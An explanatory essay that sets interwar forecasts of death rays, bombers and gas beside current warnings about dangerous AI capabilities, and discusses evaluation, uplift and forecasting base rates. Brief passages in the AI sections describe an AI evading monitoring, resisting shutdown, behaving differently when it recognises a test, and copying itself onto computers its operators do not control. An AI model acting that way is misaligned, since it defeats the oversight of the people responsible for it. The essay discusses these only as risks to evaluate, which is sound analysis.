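# Interwar weapons forecasts and how to judge claims about dangerous AI capabilities

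## Weapons forecasts between the wars and warnings about AI today

Between the world wars, from 1918 to 1939, many people tried to predict what the next war would be like. Inventors announced rays that would stop an aeroplane's engine in flight. Air officers described bomber fleets that would force a country to surrender in days. Chemists, novelists and generals wrote about gas, deliberately spread disease and, less often, atomic energy. Some of these dangers came, some came but did far less than forecast, and some were never real. Governments had to decide beforehand what to do about all of them.

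People who deal with artificial intelligence are in much the same position today. Researchers and companies warn that AI systems can do, or soon will do, things that could hurt very large numbers of people, and somebody has to judge those warnings before it is clear whether they are right. The interwar forecasts are useful examples because we now know how they turned out. However, the historians who studied them were writing about bombers and rays, so any lesson for AI is an inference from their cases rather than something they found.

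### Why people expected worse

Poison gas had shown during the war how quickly a weapon could go from useless to terrible. French tear-gas grenades did almost nothing in August 1914, and German shells filled with irritants failed that October and again the following January, as Faith recounts in *Gas Warfare* (2016). A sceptic could have cited these failures in February 1915 and would have been wrong within three months. On 22 April, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers under the chemist Fritz Haber opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the cloud over unprotected defenders. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns any skin it touches and sometimes injured soldiers days after an attack.

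Bombing developed just as quickly. A German seaplane dropped the first bomb on British soil on Christmas Eve 1914. According to Castle's *London, Bombing of* (2016), airships reached London the next May, and Gotha aeroplanes bombed it in daylight from June 1917. The raids killed about 1,400 people in the whole war, far fewer than died in the trenches, but the dead included 18 children at a school in Poplar, in east London. After another daylight raid in July 1917, newspapers complained that the city had neither warning nor effective defences, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), a post on the British government's history blog. In August a committee under General Jan Smuts told the War Cabinet that devastating enemy cities and industry from the air might soon become "the principal operations of war", in a passage reprinted on the military history website Weapons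 and Warfare.

The armistice also came before the armies had used everything they were preparing. In 1924 Winston Churchill, who had been Britain's minister of munitions, described the campaign the Allies would have fought in 1919, with thousands of aeroplanes over German cities and gases against which the Germans could not have obtained masks in time. He wrote that every army had filed its designs away and was improving them in peacetime. His essay, "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", covers nearly all the interwar fears about weapons. He asked whether electrical rays might stop motor cars and bring down aircraft, whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might destroy a block of buildings, and whether wireless might steer explosives to a city with no pilot aboard. He was surer about disease, and wrote that more than one great country was studying how to spread it on purpose. *Churchill Asks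 the Perennial Question* (Freeman, 2010) links the essay to Churchill's friendship with the Oxford professor Frederick Lindemann. Officials of the League of Nations, the international body founded after the war to keep the peace, reprinted the essay as a pamphlet in the United States, where over 250,000 copies went out in two weeks.

"The next war" became a stock phrase soon after the First World War. The American journalist Will Irwin remarked in *The Next War* that it had entered military discussion within two years of the armistice, and that the reactionary newspapers of Berlin, Vienna, Budapest and Paris printed it many times a day. The historian Brett Holman (2020) writes in *Spectre and spectacle* that "interwar" describes how many people in Britain felt at the time, not only how historians later labelled the period. They felt that they were living between two wars, and that the second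 would be worse.

### The weapons

Most of these forecasts centred on the bomber. Forecasters took the aeroplanes of 1918, imagined hundreds or thousands of better ones, and concluded that a sudden bombing offensive could force a country to surrender within days or weeks. This theory was called the knock-out blow. Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, finds its first appearance in a 1916 article by the aviation pioneer Claude Grahame-White and the journalist Harry Harper, and credits Brigadier-General P. R. C. Groves with popularising it through a series in The Times in March 1922. Ten years later Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons that "The bomber will always get through".

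Poison gas was the most familiar of the new weapons, since hundreds of thousands of soldiers had already suffered from it. After 1918, forecasters began to expect that aircraft would drop it on towns, where few people would own a mask. They still expected this after the Geneva Protocol of 1925, an international agreement against its use.

A death ray was a supposed beam that could kill people, stop engines or destroy aircraft at a distance. The best-known claimant was the British inventor Harry Grindell Matthews, who announced his in 1924. Holman's *The death ray men* (2009), a post on his research blog Airminded, lists twenty-five other claims from before 1939. He suspects that some are duplicates and that many more are still to be found. Despite the name, most of the public interest was in defence, since a ray that stopped engines would have stopped bombers.

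Physicists knew that atomic nuclei held far more energy than any explosive, but they disagreed about whether anyone would ever release it.

Radar detects and locates objects by the radio waves they reflect. British work on it began in 1935, when the Air Ministry asked a radio scientist whether a death ray was possible, and continued in secret. Newspaper readers who had been hearing about such rays for a decade heard almost nothing about radar.

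### The forecasters

The forecasters included independent inventors, who had something to sell, and air-power advocates, who had a policy to promote. Groves, for example, wanted the government to subsidise civil aviation so that Britain could assemble a huge bomber fleet in wartime. Colonel J. F. C. Fuller, a soldier who wrote widely on future war, predicted in a book that London after an air attack would be "one vast raving Bedlam" for several days (reviewed in "Putting Armies To Sleep", Hokitika Guardian, 1923).

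Scientists also expressed differing views on war and future weapons. In *Callinicus*, a short 1925 book on chemical warfare, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued that war could be prevented only by studying its causes scientifically, as had happened with epidemics, and not by objecting to it. In a 1931 press report headlined *Gas Warfare*, Professor Parsons, secretary of the American Chemical Society, called talk of death rays shattering cities "perfect nonsense" and doubted that chemists anywhere were making a special effort to develop new gases.

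Novelists dramatised the specialists' speculations. In the 1934 novel *Invasion from the Air*, eight hundred German aircraft break through to bomb and gas British cities just after war is declared. In Airminded's *Facing Armageddon*, the text of a talk, Holman points out that such fiction in turn influenced the serious debate, and that the two were often remarkably alike.

Peace campaigners used the same material. Woker, a Swiss professor, saw a demonstration of gas at an American arsenal in 1924 and described her horror in *The Next War, A War of Poison Gas*, a pamphlet for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The visit led her into a long campaign against chemical weapons. David Davies, a philanthropist and former Liberal MP who wanted an international air force to police the world, wrote in 1934 that a nation with mastery of the air could kill every person in a hostile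 country "with ease".

Holman (2009) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *The Next War in the Air*, that by the 1930s the idea of a knock-out blow by bombers was close to an orthodoxy among pacifists and militarists alike. Their agreement was probably weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because both camps were extrapolating from the same short series of raids and both could use a frightening forecast to support their case.

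### What respectable experts expected in 1933

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *What would be the character of a new war?* (1933) is a better guide to informed opinion than the claims about rays or the novels. The Union, an association of members of national parliaments, set up an inquiry with the coming disarmament talks in mind and invited soldiers, economists, scientists, lawyers, psychologists and others to give their opinions, "guided only by their professional conscience". Eighteen people contributed, among them the French General Requin, the German General von Metzsch, Fuller (by now a major-general), Woker and the economist Eli Heckscher, who wrote on how a country at war would raise money. A small edition came out first, and in early 1933 the London publisher Gollancz issued a cheap one for the general public.

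*The Next War*, a 1933 review in The Spectator, welcomed the book for its sobriety. The reviewer wrote that it was the work of experts reasoning from the last war and from later advances in machinery and chemistry, not of H. G. Wells using his imagination. Their forecasts were still very like Wells's. The experts said that air attack was already a hundred times more destructive than in the World War, and that secret new gases could fall on an unprotected population. They also considered deadly epidemics and the "subtle bombardment of the human organism" by new forms of energy possible weapons. They disagreed over whether a mechanised army would need more soldiers or fewer, but agreed that the whole nation would be in the war. Woker expected "mass murder of the civilian population".

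Newspapers on the other side of the world picked this up within days. *Terrors of War* (Hokitika Guardian, 1933) led with the claim that it would be safer at the front than at home. It reported forecasts of thermite bombs that would burn at 3,000 degrees and burn worse if doused with water, and of pilotless aircraft directed by planes too high to see. It mentioned only in passing the "familiar predictions" of air raids and gas killing millions within hours, which readers evidently already knew by 1933.

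These forecasts were not all equally supported. Fuller could cite recent night air manoeuvres over London, in which the defenders had sighted only 16 of the raiders. The reviewer's summary gives no comparable evidence for the new forms of energy or for the figure of a hundred times. Experts also contradicted one another, so credentials alone could not settle the matter. Some of the contributors thought an enemy would spread germs and poison reservoirs. An earlier League of Nations committee, with members from the Pasteur Institute, Harvard and other leading institutions, had considered the same question. *Horrible Prospects*, Time's article on the committee's report, was grim about gas, of which more than 1,000 kinds might be available, but described the danger from bacteria as comparatively small. An exploding shell would destroy the bacteria inside it, and cities could filter and purify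 their water and vaccinate their people.

### Dangerous capabilities in AI

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause or enable severe harm. It counts as dangerous even if nobody ever misuses it. Systems without dangerous capabilities may still do damage through ordinary errors.

People test whether a system has such a capability by running an evaluation, a structured test of what it can do or tends to do. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run tests. Evaluators usually start with a scenario for how harm could come about, pick a step that people find hard, and build a harmless task that stands in for it. They give the model the tools and time an attacker might give it, and preferably use a version that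 does not refuse, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Then they compare its score with a threshold. Either result can mislead, because a model may fail if the testers did not bring out its full ability, or pass if the task was easier than the real step.

For many harms the score alone is the wrong number, because people could already do some of the work with a search engine and a textbook. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other tools they have. In the simplest design they divide volunteers at random into two groups, give only one group the AI, and subtract:

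uplift = success rate with the AI − success rate with other tools only

In a hypothetical trial where 35% of the first group and 20% of the second finish the task, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends on who the volunteers are, because a model can help a beginner a great deal without helping a specialist at all. Anyone making a claim about uplift therefore has to specify which users it applies to.

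Most of the serious warnings concern cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. AI systems can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, which helps attackers break in and also helps defenders make repairs. Evaluators can test this fairly directly by having a model attack a practice network and seeing how far it gets. Biological weapons are harder to test because nobody can ethically run the whole experiment. The worry is that a model could guide someone through obtaining, growing or altering a dangerous microbe, so evaluators use written questions, laboratory troubleshooting and trials with harmless organisms instead. Unlike the other two dangers, loss of control needs no malicious user. The AI system itself acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, for instance by evading monitoring or resisting being shut down. Evaluators test for this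 by giving a model an opportunity to misbehave in a simulated workplace, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it.

As of December 2026, the leading public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They can operate computers on their own for long stretches and often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best public closed models. Methods for making these systems reliably do what people intend are still imperfect.

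### The question

Warnings about AI are easier to judge than claims about death rays in one respect, because the AI systems exist and people outside the companies can try many of them. People still disagree about how much harm these systems could do and how soon. The evidence on that is as mixed as the evidence about new weapons was in 1933, and includes real tests, extrapolations and guesses.

Radar and the death ray are the sharpest comparison from the interwar period because they had so much in common. Both involved sending invisible waves at an aeroplane, and both promised a defence against the bomber when most people thought there was none. Newspapers campaigned for the death ray, and Grindell Matthews made a film about it with the Pathé company, while the few officials and scientists behind radar kept quiet. The choice between them looks easy in hindsight, but a person judging an AI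 warning doesn't have hindsight, so the comparison should test whether a careful judge could have told radar from the death ray using only the information available at the time.

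## Stating a forecast exactly and marking whether it came true

"Bombers will destroy civilisation in the next war" sounds like a single prediction. It contains at least five, and between 1939 and 1945 some of them came true and others didn't. People who disagree about whether the interwar forecasters were right are often marking different parts of the same sentence. It helps to write the parts out separately:

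1. The thing is possible, meaning that no law of nature rules it out.
2. It reaches a stated performance, such as a range or a success rate.
3. It does so by a stated date.
4. Somebody who might use it has it.
5. Using it has a stated effect.

This list is a working tool inferred from the interwar cases, and another judge might cut the parts differently.

Each part mostly depends on the ones above it, so a forecast can be weak overall even when most of its parts look strong. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance that a weapon is possible. Then, assuming each time that the earlier parts hold, they give 80% for the performance, 50% for the date, 90% for somebody having it and 20% for the effect. The chance of the whole forecast coming true is

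0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 0.07

or about 7%, although the same person could truthfully tell a newspaper that the weapon is almost certainly possible. The multiplication gives too low an answer if there are other routes to the same effect, for instance through a different weapon. And 7% may be quite enough to act on if the effect is bad enough.

### Baldwin's bombers

Baldwin's speech to the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 is good practice material because he was unusually definite. Holman notes on Airminded that Baldwin was then Lord President of the Council, a cabinet post with no major duties.

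In a passage reprinted in CSIS's *A Fear for the Future* (2020), Baldwin warned that bombers could hit any town within reach of an aerodrome "within the first five minutes" of the next war, on a scale unimaginable in the last one. He finished by telling young men not to blame their elders when "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be". One member said afterwards that every school should post the speech, according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

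Air-power theorists used Baldwin's line "the bomber will always get through" to promote the bomber, although he was asking for tight limits on it, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* explains. In a later debate, the government and the Labour opposition both accepted the line, but Baldwin took it to prove that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour took it to prove that building more was futile, as Holman describes in Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019). Both sides could accept it because it is a claim only about the bomber's performance and leaves open what happens after the bomber arrives.

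Most of Baldwin's forecast proved correct. Bombing cities was clearly possible, since Germany had done it in the First World War. Baldwin said "the next war" instead of giving a date, but anyone could recognise that event, and it began less than seven years later. By then all the major European powers had bombers.

The forecast of the bombers' performance is harder to mark. "Always" was wrong for individual bombers, because defenders shot down many, but some aircraft in most large raids reached their targets. The five-minute figure was wrong for London, where heavy bombing began a year after Britain declared war. But Baldwin said only that bombers *could* strike that quickly, so someone defending the forecast might reply that the ability existed and nobody used it.

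The effect did not happen. In his April 2026 Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around seven percent of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. He also thinks that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths in the Second World War. If Baldwin had forecast a death toll of seven percent, he would have been right about the number but wrong about the cause, since he said that no force would do more than the bomber to wipe out civilisation.

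### An AI warning in the same form

Landau-Taylor wrote his essay partly to argue against the current warning that AI will soon exterminate humanity. He traces the most influential version of this warning to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Landau-Taylor's summary, a sufficiently intelligent machine would by default kill everyone as it pursued its own goals, unless researchers matched those goals exactly to human ones on the first try.

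Landau-Taylor doesn't really dispute the possibility. He calls it obvious that intelligent nonhuman minds would be in natural competition with people. The level of performance is much vaguer, because "sufficiently intelligent" has no unit and nobody could tell from a test result whether a system had reached it.

The date depends on who is giving the warning. Yudkowsky deliberately doesn't name one. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario published in 2025, did name years, but many readers misunderstood them. Its forecasters later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while their medians ranged from 2028 to 2032. A median here is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It can fall later than the most likely single year because the less likely years that follow can together hold a lot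 of probability. A critic who marks the forecast wrong because AGI hasn't arrived by 1 January 2028 will be misreading it. The years are also for the building of AGI, and a date for the end of humanity would need a separate argument.

Possession works differently for AI than for bombers. A bomber needs a government to own it and order it into the air. In Yudkowsky's warning the system acts on its own, so anyone judging the warning has to ask whether anybody is running such a system, what it can access, and whether its operators can still switch it off. The predicted effect is clearer than Baldwin's because "extinction," unlike "wiped out," has an exact meaning, but nobody would be left to record that the forecast had come true.

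A smaller claim that people can check in time is therefore useful. A forecaster might predict that by the end of 2030, in a test set by outsiders, an AI system at a leading company will copy itself onto computers its operators don't control and keep running there for a month while they try to stop it. This forecast covers possibility, performance, date and possession, and needs only a probability. It doesn't show that such a system would kill anyone, so the forecaster would have to argue for that separately, and readers could see if that argument was missing.

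### Nine interwar forecasts

The table marks nine forecasts in this way. The marks are inferences from how things turned out, and a few of them are arguable.

| Forecast | Who and when | Possible | Performance | By the date | In someone's hands | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ray will stop engines or kill at a distance | Grindell Matthews, 1924 | Never shown | No | No | No | No |
| Radio echoes will locate aircraft | Robert Watson-Watt, 1935 | Yes | Yes | No date | Yes | Yes |
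| Sudden bombing will force surrender in days or weeks (the knock-out blow) | Groves, 1922 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bombers will wipe out European civilisation | Baldwin, 1932 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aircraft will gas whole cities | Woker and others, 1933 | Yes | Untested | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fire bombs will burn worse when doused | Experts reported in 1933 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | None stated |
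| A tiny bomb will destroy a town | Churchill, 1924 | Yes | Partly | No date | Yes, 1945 | Yes |
| Pilotless aircraft guided by wireless will bomb cities | Churchill, 1924 | Yes | Partly | No date | Yes, 1944 | Partly |
| Armies will spread disease on purpose | Churchill, 1924 | Yes | Partly | No date | Yes | Partly |

Watson-Watt was the radio scientist the Air Ministry had asked about death rays. His forecast is the only one with no failure or "partly" in its row, but it was secret, so a newspaper reader making the same table in 1938 would have left it out.

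The death ray forecast fails whichever part of it one judges, but most of the other verdicts depend on the part chosen. In *Shall we all commit suicide?* (Nash's Pall Mall Magazine, 1924), Churchill asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might explode with the power of 1,000 tons of cordite and flatten a whole town. Boing Boing (2012) reprinted the passage as an early vision of drone warfare. The Hiroshima bomb had roughly fifteen times that force but weighed over four tons, while the plutonium at the centre of the Nagasaki bomb was not much bigger than an orange. Churchill was right about the effect and wrong about the size, unless one counts only the plutonium. He was also asking a question, so recording it as a prediction makes him sound surer than he was.

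His forecast of pilotless aircraft is similar. German V-1 flying bombs began hitting London in June 1944, but they steered by gyroscope and compass, not by wireless. The Japanese army spread plague in China, but the outbreaks it caused were local and much smaller than the national epidemics some writers had feared.

Groves and his readers understood the knock-out blow as a sudden offensive at the start of a war, with ordinary bombs and gas. Japan's surrender, announced nine days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, does not match that forecast, although a determined defender could cite it. Japan had been at war with the United States for more than three years and had lost most of its shipping, and the Soviet Union had just attacked it.

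Most of the failures are in the last column. Someone eventually obtained eight of the nine things forecast, but only two of the eight stated effects came fully true. These counts don't give a success rate, because the forecasts were chosen for being well known or instructive. Finding a rate requires a larger collection, chosen without regard to whether the forecasts came true.

### How often forecasts come true

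The base rate is the share of similar past forecasts that came true, and it is a sensible starting point for judging a new one. The closest study to the interwar cases is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared Americans' predictions with what later happened. It covered 1,556 published predictions, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980), a sceptical review of research on expert forecasting.

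Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. This standard is generous, since a prediction from 1900 could count as a success while still unfulfilled in 1976. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, so always predicting no change would not have helped. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The table above shows the same pattern, though its nine hand-picked cases are weak evidence.

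Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific subject was not related to it at all. Armstrong reports the second result differently, writing that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better. Even if they did, an advantage that shows up only across hundreds of predictions doesn't help in choosing between two experts. Armstrong does think experts are useful for judging the present situation. If he is right, an AI researcher's opinion of what today's systems can do deserves more weight than the same person's opinion of what AI will do to society in ten years.

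*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports much higher figures. It used five works, mostly from the 1990s, that described war in about 2020, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. From these it took 81 statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided". Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army marked the statements on a scale from 0 to 1, with at least four marking each one, and the average was 0.76. In an article for a wider audience, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) wrote that long-term military predictions are right "about 70-80 percent of the time".

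Other studies found far less success. Fye's *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), the source of the lowest figure that Kott and Perconti report, found that about 38–39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those looking eleven or more years ahead. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. His panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

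The base rates of 14% and 76% differ largely because the researchers counted different things as true. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as fully true if, by 2020, someone in the developed world had built and tested a working system, had put one on sale, or was using one, even experimentally. They did not require that armies adopt the system or that it change a war. When they counted any statement that had pointed to a promising line of research, their figure rose to 89%.

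Fye's standard was much stricter about time. The predicted date could be off by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A 1932 forecast of an atomic bomb in ten years would have passed, because the window ran from 1939 to 1945. A forecast of five years would have failed because the bomb came too late. Fye found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that methods using numerical data were best at predicting when.

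Kott and Perconti would have excluded Baldwin's forecast, because they left out anything that belonged strictly to air or naval operations. Had they scored it, he would have done well, since "Bombers will be able to reach the cities of Europe" was true by 1939 and his error about civilisation would not have counted against him. They also changed forecasts that something was possible if research went well into plain statements that it would exist. Besides air and naval forecasts, they left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and statements too vague to mark, so most of the nine interwar forecasts would not have entered their sample. Kott's shorter summary doesn't mention these exclusions. The study is good evidence about weapons engineering but weak evidence about warnings of mass death.

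Forecasts from the same book can have different pass rates depending on which ones are chosen and who judges them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that Albright had eight experts rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 items on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and about 45% passed. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% rule to her own selection from the same book and passed 12 of 32, or 37.5%.

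Mullins's larger results also make the 14% look less reliable. Of the 435 forecasts she could check, drawn from sixteen documents, about 35% succeeded. The rate was nearly the same for forecasts looking ahead ten years, eleven to twenty years, and more than twenty years. Expert panels had the lowest success rate among methods with a reasonable sample, at 10 out of 61, but all 61 forecasts came from a single 1964 report.

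None of these studies shows how difficult the predictions were. Anyone can reach 100% by forecasting things that everybody already expects. Muehlhauser would have liked to compare Kahn and Wiener with a poll of other experts from 1967, but there wasn't one. He found that the two men probably expected 90–95% of their list to come true, which would make them badly overconfident. For Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he searched more widely for studies of long-range forecasts. He concluded that the few he found, including those by Kott and Perconti, by Fye, and by Albright, shared many of the same limitations.

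Figures in more popular sources need even more caution. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*, a review of Steven Schnaars's book *Megamistakes*, puts the share of technology forecasts that prove accurate at about 20%. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* gives H. G. Wells's 1901 predictions a success rate of about 80%, but that counts every prediction that was "at least partly" right.

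In several of the studies, accuracy did vary with the type of technology. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about sensing and collecting information averaged 0.95, and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94. Forecasts about weapons that strike a target in direct view averaged only 0.50. That group included lasers and radio-frequency weapons, the modern weapons most like the death ray, while radar would have belonged with the sensors. Albright's experts rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications as correct, compared with less than about half in other fields, and Fye found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than average. Albright suggested that in 1967 people could already see computers steadily improving and getting cheaper, and could extend the trend.

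For AI, this suggests using different base rates for different parts of a warning. A claim that a system will be able to do some well-defined computing task should start at perhaps 80% or more, since forecasts of this kind have the best record. A claim that it will do so by a particular year should start at around a third, based on Fye's and Mullins's results. A claim about the effect on society should start below half, based on Wise, and lower still if the effect is extreme. These are rough starting points inferred from studies of other subjects, and good evidence about a particular system should quickly outweigh them.

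### Choosing the examples afterwards

People usually argue from a few cases they remember because those cases were striking, rather than from collections like these. This selection bias can support either side.

The philosopher Toby Ord and Yudkowsky have both used famous mistakes to argue that people shouldn't relax when experts call a technology impossible or remote. They draw on the same small group of cases, including Rutherford on atomic energy, Fermi on the nuclear chain reaction and Wilbur Wright on flight. These cases show that leading experts can be wrong shortly before an invention arrives, but very little about how often this happens. If experts made 1,000 such denials and were right 95% of the time, there would be 50 mistakes. If they were right half the time, there would be 500, and someone looking for four good examples would find them in either case.

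The four cases would be very different evidence if they had been drawn at random. The chance of four failures would be about 6% if experts were wrong half the time, and about six in a million if they were wrong 5% of the time. The same four stories would then favour the first error rate over the second by a factor of 10,000.

Chosen cases can still show the minimum share of inventions that surprised experts. If historians could agree on the fifty most important inventions, and could find three that surprised nearly every expert, then at least 6% of the fifty did. That would be a good reason for somebody who assumed that experts are practically never wrong to change their mind.

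Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid selection bias by choosing forecasters before looking at their results. He had a stake in the answer because he believes AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to know whether such long-range predictions deserve attention. He chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, who became famous for their stories, and had researchers judge whether the predictions in their non-fiction came true. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. One reader replied that this may not have removed the bias, because writers whose futures looked ridiculous within a few decades would probably not have stayed famous enough to be included.

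Readers also argued over the marking. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The researchers and one reader disagreed only about what kind of space travel he had promised. The researchers marked the forecast wrong because, in context, he was describing elderly people retiring to the Moon. The reader thought it should count as right because the first satellite went up only eight years later.

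### A list of failed apocalypses

Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium uses the same kind of evidence as Ord and Yudkowsky to argue in the opposite direction. He lists the technological disasters that many people have expected since 1918: war with modern weapons, worldwide nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution, and global warming. None has destroyed civilisation. He thinks people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years, and that they want more such stories than the facts can support. He presents the fear of AI as the latest of these fears.

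He accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged separately, and that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. He also identifies a real fault in many warnings, which jump from "this is possible in principle" to "this is happening soon". A forecaster who does this has supported the first of the five parts but assumed the date. Still, he uses the list to make readers more doubtful about AI, and it is fair to ask how much more doubtful it should make them.

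A list of failed apocalypses is hard to interpret because only survivors can write one. If every one of a thousand civilisations faced six threats, each with a 10% chance of destroying it, about 530 would survive, and an essayist in any of them could list six failed apocalypses. If each threat had only a 1% chance, about 940 would survive, and their essayists could write the same list. Survival is more likely in the safer case, so it may still be some evidence that the risk was low, but philosophers disagree about how much.

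This objection applies only to forecasts of human extinction. If bombers had wiped out European civilisation, newspapers in New Zealand could have reported it. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, historians would have survived to write about it. So Baldwin's failed forecast and the failed overpopulation forecasts are evidence that people exaggerate, and Landau-Taylor is right to use them. They are much better evidence against a forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment or a serious war than against a forecast of extinction.

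The number of cases is also very small. Even if six disasters each had a 39% chance of happening, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of them happened. Not all six forecasts have clearly failed, either. Nuclear winter is a forecast of what would follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Landau-Taylor can fairly criticize the models behind it, as he does using smoke from the oil fires of 1991 and the Canadian wildfires of 2017, but the absence of a nuclear winter so far doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. By his own account, pollution did less harm than people feared partly because wealthy countries spent money on preventing it.

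The war forecasts are the most awkward entry on the list, because much of what they predicted came true. Landau-Taylor says that "The promised new weapons arrived, most notably the nuclear bomb", and that bombing burned London, Dresden and Tokyo. He marks these forecasts as failures because civilisation survived, which is correct for the effect they predicted. But someone who had concluded in 1932 that the whole subject was hysteria would have been wrong about nearly everything else. The list also leaves out disasters that few people expected. According to Landau-Taylor, there was no widespread fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation, and many people thought humanity was leaving such wars behind.

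The essay gives a good reason to ask for more evidence from anyone who forecasts the end of civilisation, especially about the steps between a new capability and its effects, but hardly any reason to doubt that the capability is coming. Landau-Taylor recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits, and a physicist could have begun doing that for the death ray in 1924 with calculations on paper.

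## Calculating what is possible: the death ray and radar

In January 1935 H. E. Wimperis, director of research at Britain's Air Ministry, asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the Radio Research Station at Slough, whether radiation could damage an enemy aircraft. Wimperis was setting up a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard to look for better defences against bombers, but it had not yet met. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* credits Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, with the calculations in Watson-Watt's reply. They ruled out the death ray, and similar calculations then showed that radio waves could probably detect an aircraft.

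### Warming a pilot by two degrees

No one can calculate whether a ray could disable a bomber without first defining "disable". According to *Precursors to Radar* (Austin, 1999), the ministry wanted to know whether a ray could immobilise either the aircraft or its pilot, whose body it would have to warm by at least 2°C (enough to cause a high fever).

Watson-Watt's reply treated the pilot as 75 kilograms of water with one square metre facing the ray, and allowed ten minutes to heat him from 600 metres away. Anyone can redo the sum from these assumptions:

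1. Heating 75 kg of water by 2°C takes 75 × 4.2 × 2 ≈ 630 kilojoules.
2. Delivering that in 600 seconds takes about 1.05 kilowatts, all of it landing on one square metre.
3. A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over a sphere. At 600 metres, the sphere has an area of 4π × 600² ≈ 4.5 million square metres.
4. The transmitter must therefore radiate 1.05 kW × 4.5 million ≈ 4.7 gigawatts.

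This is close to the 5 gigawatts that Austin reports for a dipole, the simplest kind of radio antenna.

Human tissue stores less heat than water, about 3.5 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree, so a real pilot of 75 kg would have to absorb 75 × 3.5 × 2 ≈ 525 kilojoules to warm by two degrees. With the same range and exposure, the required power drops to about 4 gigawatts. A dipole also radiates more strongly to its sides than in other directions, which could bring the figure down to 2.4 gigawatts. These corrections hardly matter, because even 2.4 gigawatts is 240,000 times the 10 kilowatts that the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry radiated.

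A better antenna makes far more difference. Radar Pages explains that one that concentrates its power towards the pilot by a factor of about 158 (22 decibels) cuts the power required to 30 megawatts. Austin writes that even more elaborate antennas would still have needed hundreds of kilowatts at wavelengths of a few metres, which no country could then produce.

Nearly all the assumptions favour the ray. The pilot is assumed to absorb everything that reaches him and lose no heat, but a kilowatt per square metre is about the strength of midday sunshine, which people cope with by sweating. He is also assumed to stay within 600 metres for ten minutes. A bomber flying at 300 km/h would cross that circle in less than fifteen seconds, so heating him in that time would take at least forty times the power. Watson-Watt added that the aircraft's metal would shield the crew and engine. The ray failed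 even under these favourable assumptions, so nobody had to agree on realistic ones for the pilot or bomber.

### Finding the bomber instead

Watson-Watt's reply ended by mentioning "the still difficult, but less unpromising, problem of radio detection". Wilkins had reason to think it promising. According to Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision*, he remembered that Post Office engineers had written a report about aircraft disturbing their radio reception in 1931 and 1932. Since the effect was known to exist, the remaining task was to work out how strong it was.

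Wilkins and Watson-Watt expected radio waves to make a current flow back and forth in a bomber's metal wings, which would then send out waves of their own. This works best when the metal is half as long as the wave. A typical night bomber had a wingspan of about 25 metres, so they chose a wavelength of 50 metres. They imagined the aircraft 6 kilometres up and 6 kilometres away along the ground, about 8.5 kilometres from the transmitter in a straight line. Austin reconstructs the rest of the calculation as follows, for each ampere of current in the transmitting antenna.

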